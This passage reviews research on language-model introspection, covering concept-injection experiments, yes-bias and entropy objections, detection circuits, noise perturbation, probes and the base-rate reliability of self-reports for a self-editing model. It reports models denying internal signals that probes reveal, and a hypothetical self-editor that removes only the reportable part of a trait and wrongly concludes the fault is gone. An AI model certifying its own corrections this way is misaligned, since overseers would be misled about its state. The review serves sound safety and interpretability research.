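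Lindsey's simplest proposal for the first experiment is an anomaly detector, a part of the network that responds when activations differ from what is normal in the current context. An MLP layer could do this for a fixed baseline by assigning one neuron to each direction it monitors. The real mechanism would have to be more complicated, because normal activations depend on the prompt. It may also monitor only certain directions, which would explain why a model fails to detect some concepts at strengths that are sufficient for others. No model encountered injections during training, so any such detector must have developed for another purpose, and Lindsey does not know what it was.

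A simpler mechanism can explain the second experiment. An attention block has several heads, each of which copies information from selected earlier tokens. An instruction to repeat a line could activate heads that read the words from early layers, while a question about thoughts could activate heads that read concepts from later ones. The two kinds of information might also lie in the same layers but along different directions.

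For the prefill experiment, Lindsey suggests a consistency check. An attention head selects tokens by comparing a "query" vector computed at the current token with a "key" vector at each earlier token. If the query represents the word that appeared and the key represents the word the model had planned, a poor match would indicate that someone else had supplied the word. Such a check would help a model resist prefilled answers.

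Neither an anomaly detector nor a consistency check would be much help in finding a lasting habit acquired in training, though both seem better suited to finding a recent or external change. If a model has learned to flatter, praise-related activations are normal for it whenever it reviews an essay, so an anomaly detector would not flag them. The habit also affects both the planned answer and the actual one, so the two would match.

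### The effect of post-training

A base model is trained only to predict text, and post-training then teaches it to act as an assistant. The base models that Lindsey tested generally had high false-positive rates, and none named injected concepts more often than it falsely reported an injection on control trials. The ability to distinguish injection trials from control trials therefore seems to depend on post-training.

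The type of post-training matters too. Lindsey also tested unreleased "helpful-only" variants, which start from the same base models but are trained to avoid refusals, with less emphasis on honesty and harmlessness. Some of these variants often reported thoughts that nobody had injected, but the helpful-only versions of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 succeeded significantly more often than they gave false positives. Some of the older production models, by contrast, were reluctant to take part. Reluctance lowers the score because, under Lindsey's grading instructions, an answer fails if the model denies having thoughts or the ability to introspect.

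*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found a similar effect in Google's open model Gemma3-27B. Removing the direction associated with refusals from the model's activations raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. A low score can therefore reflect a trained habit of denial as well as a lack of access, so Lindsey's 20% is not necessarily an upper limit on what Opus 4.1 could detect. Other papers have also adapted the protocol for open models, including *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) and *Latent Introspection* (2026).

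### A later test on Claude Sonnet 4.5

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers reported a variant of the test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used the Jacobian lens, a method that finds a direction for each token in the vocabulary. Adding a token's direction makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand texts, to produce that token immediately or later. The paper defines an activation's J-space component as the part that a few of these directions can account for.

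As before, the prompt mentioned that someone might have implanted a thought. This time, the researchers prefilled the model's answer with the claim that it had detected one, so the model only had to name the thought. Without an injection, its most likely answer was "elephant". When the researchers injected the direction for another word, such as "lightning", over the user's message, the model named that word in most trials. The injection did not make it write "lightning" earlier in its answer.

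This success rate is much higher than 20%, but the two figures aren't comparable, because the model didn't have to detect the injection in the later test. The result is evidence that Sonnet 4.5 can name an injected concept, but not that it can notice one. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says Claude was asked what, if anything, it noticed, and omits the prefilled claim.

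The researchers also tested which part of a concept vector the report depends on. They made vectors with Lindsey's recipe and split each into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance, measured as squared length. But when they injected it alone, rescaled to the same length as the other vectors, the model named the concept nearly as often as with a pure Jacobian lens direction. The remainder produced few reports, even at several times the strength.

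So a model's reports may depend on a small part of how it represents a concept, while its behavior depends on the rest. In an example from Anthropic, researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then named the language as French, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A self-editing model that checked its work by introspection could similarly remove only the part of a trait that it can report, conclude that the trait is gone, and go on behaving as before.

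## Detection: can a model tell that its activations were changed?

Detection means correctly reporting that something altered an activation. Opus 4.1 seemed to do this in Lindsey's experiments, because it reported an injected thought only on trials that contained one. But an injection could also make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. That would be a serious problem for a self-editing model, because it would also distort the answers to follow-up questions, such as whether the fault was in a particular layer and whether an edit had removed it.

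### A push towards "yes" on every question

A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If the model has to answer YES or NO, the logit for YES minus the logit for NO shows which answer is more likely. A difference of 0 means the two answers are equally likely, and a difference of −4 means the chance of YES is about 2%.

Hahami and colleagues measured this difference in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model. They injected a concept while the model read a sentence, then asked whether it had detected an injected thought in that sentence. Without an injection, the difference was −3.96, a strong lean towards NO. The strongest injection at the first layer raised it by 3.19, but the model would still usually have answered NO. After they corrected for its initial preference for NO, detection accuracy was 97.3%.

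They then repeated the injections with questions whose correct answer is no, such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" The same injection raised the difference by 3.22. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by only 0.01 on average. The general push therefore explains all of this model's apparent success at yes/no detection. Still, the model had some information about the injection, because it could often identify which of ten sentences had received it.

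This result may not apply to larger models. Lindsey ran a similar control on Opus 4.1, which did not answer "yes" to unrelated questions more often.

### A loss of confidence

*Introspection or entropy?*, a study of 14 open models, argues that Lindsey's control could have missed such a push because it counted answers instead of measuring logits. Suppose an injection adds 3 to the logit difference between YES and NO on every question. A detection question that starts at −1 moves to 2, and the chance of YES rises from 27% to 88%. A question about whether the Earth is flat might start at −10 and move to −7, which leaves the chance of YES below 0.1%. A count of answers would show a large effect on the first question and none on the second.

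The study also proposes that the shifts could instead come from higher entropy, meaning that the model spreads its probability more evenly over the possible answers. An injection that raises entropy makes the model less sure of whatever it would otherwise have said, so a confident NO moves towards YES.

To distinguish a loss of confidence from a push towards YES, the study reversed the questions so that the right answer was YES, as in "Is the Earth round?" A push towards YES would then strengthen the right answer, while a loss of confidence would weaken it. Several models, including a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, moved towards NO, but others moved towards YES. The loss of confidence was clearer across individual questions, where the injection moved scores back towards zero, and moved them more the further they had started from it in either direction.

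Averaged over the 14 models, injections shifted answers to the detection question towards YES no more than they shifted answers to factual questions. But the models differed widely. In one small Qwen model, answers to the detection question moved 4.14 further towards YES than answers to the factual questions, and in a larger one they moved 2.83 less far. The near-zero average difference therefore doesn't rule out that some individual models detect injections.

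The study also asked models about one concept, such as oceans, while injecting a very different one, such as masquerades. No model answered YES significantly more often when the concepts matched. This is evidence that the answer does not depend on the concept, but a model that could detect a disturbance without identifying its content would produce the same result.

A loss of confidence can't explain every "yes" either. If an injection only shrinks the difference between YES and NO, YES never becomes more likely than NO. Yet in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma3-27B reported an injection on 97% of trials with the concept "trees", and never on trials without an injection.

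### Disturbances that come from the prompt

Singh and colleagues accept that some models can distinguish injection trials from normal ones, but question what the models detect. In the usual experiment, the model's state is unusual on every injection trial, so a model that detected only that something was unusual would get a perfect score.

They therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and must mention it in every response. Nothing changes the activations directly. The table shows how often two models claimed an injection when their only options were "injection" and "no injection".

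| What the experimenters did | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 19.6% |
| Injected a concept | 10.9% | 35.8% |
| Wrote the obsessive prompt | 48.5% | 32.9% |

Gemma reported an injection over four times as often after strange text as after an actual injection. Singh and colleagues then offered "prompt manipulation" as a third option. In one version of this test, Llama-3.1-70B called a real injection an injection 40.2% of the time and a prompt manipulation 37.6% of the time. It called an obsessive prompt, which was the actual prompt manipulation, an injection 17.3% of the time and a prompt manipulation 27.7% of the time. Its answers differed between the two conditions, but it was more likely to say "prompt manipulation" after an injection than after an obsessive prompt.

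A self-editing model needs to tell these causes apart. If a user's prompt has strongly activated the model's representation of olives, the remedy is to remove the prompt. If the model attributed the change to a fault in its weights, it would edit weights that didn't need fixing.

Singh and colleagues also examined an experiment in which a model sees sentences labelled according to its own activations and must predict the labels of new sentences. A simple classifier that saw only the input words did as well as the models. When the researchers used labels unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the models did little better than if they had always chosen the more common label. The models' success with the original labels therefore did not require access to their activations. Concept injection avoids this problem because the text is the same with and without an injection.

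The paper does not conclude that models lack introspection. However, even a model that passed the three-way test might be using a simple alarm. Singh and colleagues would find the evidence for introspection more convincing if the internal signal responded to many kinds of abnormality and the model also used it for other purposes, such as hedging its answers. The signal would also need to respond to the interventions themselves rather than to a side effect such as unusually long activation vectors.

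### Causal bypass

An intervention can cause a model to give an accurate report that isn't grounded in the state it describes. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) calls this causal bypassing. The injection changes the answer without passing through any representation of the altered state, as when it simply makes the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Training can also cause this. If developers train a model to take risks, the training might separately teach it to call itself a risk-taker. Its self-description would be true but wouldn't depend on its risk-taking.

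Morris and Plunkett first thought that Lindsey's detection result avoided this problem. A vector for capital letters is unrelated to the idea of an injection, so they saw no direct way for it to make a model claim it had received one. A commenter suggested a way, using an analogy in which someone bets a playwright $1,000 that the word "aardvark" won't fit naturally into a play. In one scene, a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether the patient notices anything. The playwright, who has not seen an aardvark, wins the bet by having the patient say "yes" and describe one. An injected concept might similarly make a model more likely to say "yes" because that answer lets it mention the concept next. Morris and Plunkett then added a note that the experiment might not rule out a bypass.

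Lindsey revised the prompt in response to this objection, letting the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* includes a stricter version that rewards the model for detecting an injection but penalizes it for mentioning any concept. Models still detected some injections and gave no false positives. Given the penalty, they had no apparent reason to claim an injection just to mention a concept.

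### A circuit for detection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives the most detailed reply to these objections. It tested seven versions of the prompt on Gemma3-27B and the larger Qwen3-235B. The original prompt produced no false positives in either model, and neither did a sceptical version that understated how often injections occurred. But false positives appeared when the prompt didn't mention injection or described it in vague, suggestive terms, and when Gemma had to write the answer as a story or for a character named Bob.

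Gemma's base model claimed an injection on 42.3% of normal trials and about as often on injection trials. To find out when the difference emerges, the researchers tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers publish checkpoints from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, OLMo claimed an injection 11.5 percentage points less often on injection trials than on normal ones. The next stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. After DPO, OLMo claimed an injection 9.8 points more often on injection trials than on normal ones.

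The researchers then trained the fine-tuned version themselves. DPO on 5,000 pairs produced an advantage of 14.4 points, while reversing the preferences produced a deficit of 21.8. Training the model only to imitate the preferred answers left a deficit of 13.5 points, so the comparison between good and bad answers seems to matter more than the good answers alone. The subject matter made little difference, since removing any one topic from the training data preserved the effect.

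Two results count against the idea that some concept vectors just contain a "yes" direction. The researchers compared concepts that Gemma often detected with those it rarely did, and found the direction that best separated the two groups' averages. For the often-detected concepts, replacing the component along this direction with one from the other group lowered detection from 66.1% to 39.0%. Replacing everything except this component lowered it to 44.4%, so both parts contributed to detection. The researchers also took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between their vectors, once as it was and once reversed. In 23.3% of pairs, Gemma reported an injection both times. A single "yes" direction could not produce this result, because reversing the vector would reverse the push toward "yes".

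The researchers traced the process through two groups of features:

- **Evidence carriers** lie mostly in the layers just after the injection. Each responds more strongly as the activation moves along its own preferred direction. Some relate to a particular concept, such as geological terms for "granite", while others respond to interjections in informal text. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and no small group is essential.
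- **Gates** lie in later layers and promote the answer "no". They are most active when nobody has injected anything, and the evidence carriers suppress them. With the gates suppressed, the model can say "yes".

The researchers tested this account by changing the features. On injection trials, they reset the leading gates to their normal values, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from injection trials into normal trials, the model falsely claimed an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Removing the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. By contrast, removing the 200 features that most strongly promoted "yes" made no meaningful difference.

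This is strong evidence that Gemma's answer comes from several processing steps that respond to many different disturbances. It does not fully answer the entropy objection, because many of the gates are associated with negative answers in general, and suppressing them might also weaken a correct "no" on unrelated questions. The circuit also does not show that Gemma represents the disturbance as a fact about itself, since Singh and colleagues' simple alarm could have the same two stages.

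### Noise with no meaning

The bypass in the aardvark example works only when the change gives the model a concept to talk about. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) uses two changes that don't push the model towards any particular word. Dropout sets randomly chosen activation values to zero and scales up the rest, and developers sometimes use it in training to make networks more robust. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each value.

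The researchers used dropout or noise to perturb the activations of eight open models while the models read a single sentence, then asked the models whether anyone had applied a perturbation. When no perturbation had been applied, no model said "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths that still left the models able to answer simple questions, most models said "yes" at least 66% of the time for dropout and at least 95.9% for noise. Both rates are above the 50% that a loss of confidence alone could produce.

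The controls included questions with an obvious answer, such as whether an English sentence was in French. No model said "yes" to these more than 17.1% of the time under any perturbation. The researchers also asked whether a coin they had flipped before the test had landed on heads. This is a better control for a bias towards "yes", because models have no strong reason to say "no" and even a small bias could change the answer. The researchers concluded that the perturbations alone did not explain the rise in "yes" answers to the detection question.

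OLMo-3.1-32B was an exception because it rarely reported a perturbation, although it could tell which of two sentences contained one. After supervised fine-tuning but before DPO, it said "yes" more often as the perturbation grew stronger. DPO made it say "yes" less often, especially on questions with no clear answer, such as the coin flip. Fornasiere and colleagues conclude that after DPO, OLMo needed more evidence to say "yes" but was no less sensitive to perturbations.

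OLMo was already sensitive to noise before DPO, which complicates the finding that detection emerges with DPO. For concept injection, DPO may have helped mainly by stopping the model from saying "yes" on normal trials. The two experiments used different perturbations, so both conclusions could be correct.

Two of the models could also tell the perturbations apart to some extent. When asked to choose between "masking" and "jitter", Qwen3-32B correctly chose "jitter" for strong noise 86.7% of the time. When the choices were "dropout" and "noise", it strongly preferred "dropout" and correctly named strong noise only 14.5% of the time. Even so, it chose each word more often as the matching perturbation grew stronger. This pattern did not appear with 50 pairs of unrelated labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate". The technical reports on these models don't mention training with either perturbation,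 and Fornasiere and colleagues cannot explain how the models connected the words to the perturbations.

The noise results suggest that a model can detect meaningless damage to its activations as well as changes that represent concepts. They don't show that it would notice a weak fault or a lasting one, because the noise affected every layer and only one sentence.

### Information the model does not report

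A model can contain information about a change to its activations and still deny the change. *Latent Introspection* found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model usually denied an injection, although its intermediate layers contained a clear signal of it that faded in the final layers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that detection in this experiment rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work.

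In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared the information in a model's activations with the model's own reports at different stages of training. They disturbed one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which it was. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find the answer in the model's activations. Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end of base training, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. The probe reached 37.2% even before training, when the weights were random. A correct answer can therefore rely on a trace that the network's architecture leaves almost automatically, so it does not show that the model has broad access to its own workings.

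Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found a larger gap in eight models with up to 15 billion parameters. Across more than 78,000 measurements, the models' answers about whether anything had changed were no better than guesses. In the two models where Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the interventions, probes detected the changes with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes/no answer on every trial that Ferrara could score, but its confidence in that answer was noticeably lower after an intervention.

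A self-editing model that can read its activations as data could therefore learn more from a probe than from asking itself. But the probe must be trained on examples with known answers. Rubin and colleagues used 288 such trials for each probe, and nobody has such examples for an unknown fault.

Several interventions make models report more of this information. As described earlier, removing the refusal direction from Gemma3-27B raised detection by 53 percentage points. The share of injections that it both detected and named rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also used 400 concepts to train a bias vector, a fixed vector added to the output of one MLP block on every run. On 100 other concepts, the vector raised detection by 75 points without adding false positives, and detection with correct naming by 55 points. It did not much change which injection layers worked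 best, so the researchers think it mainly makes the model more willing to report what its existing circuit detects. A model's weights can include such a vector, so a self-editing model could in principle add one to improve its own detection.

In Ferrara's experiment, a model trained to report this type of intervention correctly classified 100 altered and 100 unaltered runs, even though the alterations used directions absent from its training. Singh and colleagues caution that fine-tuning may create a new mechanism for the task rather than reveal a general ability.

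Training can also target causal bypass directly. Rubin and colleagues describe a 2026 paper by Tang and colleagues, which found that accurate reports about an internal signal can rely on other information that usually accompanies it, and that training on interventions reduced this reliance. We would expect this if the interventions changed the signal separately from that information, because a model relying on the wrong cue would then give wrong answers.

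### Detection as a diagnostic test

Even a grounded report may be a poor reason to edit. Its value depends on how common faults are, just as the value of a positive medical test depends on how common the disease is. If p is the share of checks with a fault, s the share of faults that the model reports, and f the share of normal checks on which it raises a false alarm, then:

chance that a positive report is correct = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

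Opus 4.1 detected and named about 20% of injected concepts, so we can set s at 0.2. This may be too low for detection alone, which does not require a name. For f we can use 0.03, about the highest rate compatible with Lindsey's 100 control trials. Suppose that 1 in 100 checks involves a fault, and that the model checks itself 10,000 times:

- 100 checks involve a fault, and the model reports 20 of them.
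- 9,900 checks are normal, and at a rate of 3% the model raises 297 false alarms.
- Of the 317 positive reports, 20 are correct, or about 6%.

The 3% is an upper limit, and the result depends heavily on it. The table applies the same calculation to other figures, again with a fault in 1 of 100 checks.

| Model and test | Faults reported | False alarms | Positive reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
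| Opus 4.1, told about injections | 20% | 3% (upper limit) | 6% |
| The same, with a lower assumed false alarm rate | 20% | 0.1% | 67% |
| Opus 4.1, asked only about anything unusual | 42% | 20% | 2% |
| Gemma3-27B without its refusal direction | 63.8% | 7.3% | 8% |

To be fairly sure that the false alarm rate is no higher than 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 control trials with no false alarms. More sensitivity doesn't help much if false alarms also increase, as the Gemma figures show. Positive reports are also more reliable when injections are common. In Lindsey's experiment half the trials contained an injection, and at that rate a positive report would be correct 87% of the time even with 3% false alarms.

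A negative report is very weak evidence that there is no fault. Of the 9,683 checks on which the model reported nothing, 80 would still involve a fault, so the chance of a fault would have fallen only from 1% to about 0.8%.

The model could repeat the check several times. If the errors were independent, three positive reports in a row would be correct 75% of the time, but the model would report fewer than 1% of faults three times in a row. The errors are probably not independent. Gemma detected "trees" on 97% of trials and "monuments" on none, so a model might miss the same fault every time.

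A model that edited itself after every positive report would make 297 needless changes for every 20 that addressed a real fault, and each change could have side effects. It would do better to run a tool-based check after each positive report. It would then run 317 checks instead of 10,000, but would still miss 80 of the 100 faults.

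## Identification: can it name what was changed?

Identification means correctly naming the injected concept. It matters more for self-editing than detection does, because detection alone doesn't show what to edit. If Qwen3.5-0.8B detected only that something was wrong, it would still have to choose among 48 output matrices and every direction in a 1,024-dimensional space. With a name such as "exaggerated praise", it could compute a direction for the trait and weaken it.

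Correctly naming an injected concept is weaker evidence of introspection than it seems, because steering alone can produce the right name, as in Lindsey's "love" example. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* concentrates on detection for this reason, and finds that naming relies on largely separate mechanisms from detection. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), researchers injected words into two models, Mamba-3 and Nemotron. They wrote the start of the answer themselves, including the claim to have detected a thought, so neither model had to notice anything. The injected word was still the most likely next token for 49 of 101 words in Mamba-3 and 93 of 99 in Nemotron.

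### A correct alarm with the wrong name

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), philosopher Harvey Lederman and linguist Kyle Mahowald of the University of Texas at Austin tested whether models that detect an injected concept can also identify it. Using Lindsey's prompt, they injected 821 concepts (Lindsey's 50 and 771 other common nouns) into two of the largest open models. They ran 61,575 trials on Qwen3-235B, covering 15 layers and 5 strengths, and 26,272 on Llama-3.1-405B, covering 8 layers and 4 strengths. The rates below exclude incoherent answers.

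Neither model reported an injection on any control trial (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama). On injection trials, detection peaked at layer 30 in both models, at 53.9% in Qwen and 31.7% in Llama. Correct naming did not exceed 13.9% in Qwen or 12.9% in Llama at any layer.

The wrong names were often the same. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong names, 3,542 (74.8%) were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%, and "dog" ranked high in both models. Excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong answers were still more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts Lederman and Mahowald had injected. Qwen's preference for "apple" may be partly because it is a typical word for the model, which gives it a probability of 97% when prompted to "Name a word". But Llama gives it 0.01%, so this can't be the whole explanation.

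Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic: the internal signal indicates that something is unusual but not what it is. The model then completes its answer with a default noun, unless the injection is strong enough to make it produce the right word. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who sense that something has happened in their minds and make up the details.

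Three further experiments support this account:

- **Priming.** The researchers replaced the model's scripted "Ok" with the concept itself, such as "Bread". Qwen's correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection by up to 11.4. In both models, naming improved more than detection at every layer. The models still gave no false positives.
- **Stopping early.** They injected the concept into Qwen only while it read the prompt, and stopped before it answered. Detection hardly changed, but with injections at layer 50 or later, Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often.
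- **Timing.** Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer. Correct names came after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 words for injections at layer 35. Often Qwen had already claimed detection with its first word.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in two places. Lederman and Mahowald argue that if the model had some access to the injected concept's content, its wrong guesses would resemble that concept. They told the grader to accept anything in the same "semantic neighborhood", such as "weather" for lightning, so near misses counted as correct rather than as wrong guesses. But the grading doesn't explain why so many of the wrong guesses were "apple". The early-stopping result also does not hold for injections at layers 20 to 40, where Qwen mentioned the right concept about as often without continued steering. That range includes the layers where it detected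 injections best.

The detection signal is also uncertain at many layers. When the researchers showed an injected model a transcript and asked whether *another* model had received a thought, it often said "yes" as frequently as it did about itself. On 29% of trials at one of the better settings, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands, and on 16.3% it claimed to feel that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Its detection rate was higher than either figure, so Lederman and Mahowald still think it detects something. An earlier version of their paper went further, arguing that models have "direct access" to their states because they reported injections in themselves more often than in others. Lederman and Mahowald lost confidence in this argument after they found that the question about another model had been longer, and that an equally long question about the model itself also lowered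 the rate.

### Did Claude know what it was naming?

Opus 4.1 both detected and named about a fifth of the injected concepts, which seems to contradict the content-agnostic account. But Lindsey's argument from the immediacy of the reports supports only the claim that the model detected the injection. The injection was still running when the model named the concept, and could have supplied the name. Lindsey allows for this, noting that the model may have recognized only that the thought was unusual.

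To separate the explanations, researchers have to measure how often steering alone produces the name. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) measures this in six models that accept images as well as text. The researchers showed Gemma-3-27B a blank gray image and injected one of 150 concepts while it answered. When asked about injected thoughts, the model detected the injection and gave the exact word on 31.3% of trials. When asked for "the first single word that comes to your mind" under the same injection, it gave the word on 3.3%.

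This is the best evidence against the claim that correct names come only from steering, but it isn't decisive. An injected concept may face less competition when a model is asked about its thoughts than when it is asked for any word, because some words are already common answers to the second request. The result also didn't hold for the other models. One could not follow the comparison prompt, and the remaining four named the concept less often when asked about their thoughts than under steering alone. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61.3% of injections but named the concept in only 3.3%, much as Lederman and Mahowald would predict.

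Gemma's ability was also fragile. When the image showed an unrelated object, its detection rate fell from 44.7% to 15.3%, and its rate of correct naming, counting close matches, fell from 34.7% to 2.7%. With a reworded prompt and no injection, it reported an injected thought on 93% of pictures of objects. The "thoughts" it named were associations with the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple. A model that edited itself based on these reports would try to remove an ordinary response to its input.

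### A concept left in the earlier context

In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a concept into layers 21–42 of the 64-layer Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed an opening message and a fixed reply. They stopped the injection before asking whether the model detected a thought in its previous message. When a model reads a token, its attention blocks compute vectors called keys and values, which software stores for later tokens to use. The text was identical with and without an injection, so only these stored vectors could carry the concept forward.

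The model's probability of answering "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into word probabilities as if it were the final layer. When there was an injection, this showed that the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58–62, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. The researchers suggest that training on human feedback may have taught the model to deny such abilities, but they didn't test this.

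They then added to the prompt a document that explained how attention can carry information about earlier states and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. This produced the rise to 39.9% mentioned earlier, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points, to 0.8%. Texts of similar length about gardening or the history of human introspection helped much less.

But the document doesn't always help. In Llama-3.3-70B, it lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, largely because false positives rose to 97%. When the researchers asked Qwen-32B more vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", meaningless filler text gave the best accuracy, 84%. Qwen also did about as well when the prompt wrongly told it that someone had fine-tuned its weights. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues infer that Qwen can't tell what kind of change it has undergone. An editor would need to know this before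 deciding whether to change the weights.

### Measuring the information in a name

To test identification, the researchers gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts and read its probabilities for each number at layer 62. They shuffled the list between trials, so a tendency to write the word "love" could not by itself produce the right number. They summarized the answers as mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

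H = −Σ p log₂ p

One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. For nine equally likely concepts, the entropy is log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. The mutual information between the injected concept and the answer is:

I = H(answer) − H(answer given the injected concept)

A model that always named the right concept would score 3.17 bits, the maximum. A model that answered "programming" every time would score 0, even though it would be right on one trial in nine. A model that could always narrow the nine concepts to a group of three, but no further, would score log₂ 9 − log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

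Qwen-32B scored 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it. Scoring 0.61 bits is like narrowing nine equally likely candidates down to about six, and scoring 1.05 bits is like narrowing them down to a little over four. The best of 24 combinations of question and document gave 1.66 bits. These averages don't show the large differences between concepts, so the table lists the results with the document for each concept. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the chance that an answer is correct when each concept is equally common.

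| Concept | Chosen when injected | Chosen across all nine injections | Chance that the answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% | 26% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% | 33% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% | 89% |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% | 73% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% | 6% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% | 11% |

The model almost always identified "programming" when it was injected, but it also gave this answer for many other concepts, so an editor that trusted the answer would be wrong about three times in four. "Love" was a much more reliable answer, although the model missed most injections of it. Averaged over the nine concepts, the model gave the right answer a probability of about 30%, compared with 11% for guessing.

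These figures come from layer 62, and the amount of information falls before the final layer, so a model answering in words would convey less. Lederman and Mahowald object that the results show only that the effects of steering persist, not that any introspective mechanism recognizes them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. The objection matters less for editing, because an editor could use a correct name for the change whether or not the model had recognized anything.

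In a preliminary test, the researchers also injected a direction that separated the ordinary model from a version whose fine-tuning had made it broadly misaligned. That direction is closer to what a self-editor would look for than "bread" or "programming". The researchers did not count the result as detection. Answers to the questions about injection moved towards "yes" by only 2.0 points on average, while answers to debatable questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, moved by 16.6.

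### Training a model to name injections

Developers can train this ability directly. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models to report and name injected concepts. An earlier version of the paper, *Training Introspective Behavior*, covered a single model with 7 billion parameters.

The later version used 500 concepts for training. The researchers injected each vector about two-thirds of the way through the network, only at the last token of the prompt, so the injection didn't continue while the model answered. Half of the detection examples contained a concept that the model had to name. In a quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one, and the rest contained random noise or no injection. An equal number of ordinary instruction-following examples helped preserve the model's other skills.

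The test used 121 concepts absent from training. After training, Qwen2.5-7B's detection rate rose from 0.6% to 85.5%, and it named 71.4% of the concepts correctly. DeepSeek 7B's detection rate reached only 50.0% after the same training, and it named 38.9% correctly. No model reported an injection on trials without one.

Rivera and Africa had reason to expect that training would work, because a simple calculation can solve the task in principle. Suppose that activations at some position vary around a mean μ with covariance Σ, which records how much they vary in each direction. The best test for a known vector v is then the score:

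s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)

This subtracts the normal activation, gives less weight to directions that normally vary a lot, and measures how much of v remains. To name a concept, a model can compute this score for every candidate, correct for each vector's strength, and choose the best match. The calculation also implies that a score built for one vector will miss a vector that points in a different direction.

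The trained detector has this weakness. It caught 89% of vectors made with the training recipe but only 1% of vectors of the same length made by principal component analysis, a different way of extracting a direction from the same kind of data. Detection was high only when a vector pointed in roughly the same direction as the training recipe's vector for that concept. Nobody knows in advance which direction a real fault will have, so a model could pass this test and still miss it.

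The training also had side effects. Gemma 2 9B's score on GSM8K fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, though applying the weight changes at 90% strength brought it back to 33.2% without reducing detection. The Qwen models' scores fell less, but Qwen2.5-32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after the training, up from 1%, even without steering. Learning to detect steering didn't help the models resist it. When Rivera and Africa steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, all five gave the wrong answer more often than before the training. A developer who trained a model to diagnose itself this way might have to fix these side effects before using the diagnosis.

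### The cost of a wrong name

The share of detected changes that models name correctly varies widely between experiments. The last column of the table gives this share. The studies graded answers differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Model and test | Detected | Named correctly | Detections with the right name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B, injection at layer 30 | 31.7% | 12.9% | 41% |
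| Gemma3-27B without its refusal direction | 63.8% | 24.1% | 38% |
| Gemma-3-27B, blank image, exact word | 44.7% | 31.3% | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, blank image, exact word | 61.3% | 3.3% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 85.5% | 71.4% | 84% |

Removing Gemma's refusal direction did not increase the share of detections that correctly named the change, which had been 43%. Several of these graders would also accept answers too vague for an editor. A grader may accept "food" for "bread", but "pleasing the user" covers both exaggerated praise and agreement with false claims, which need different edits.

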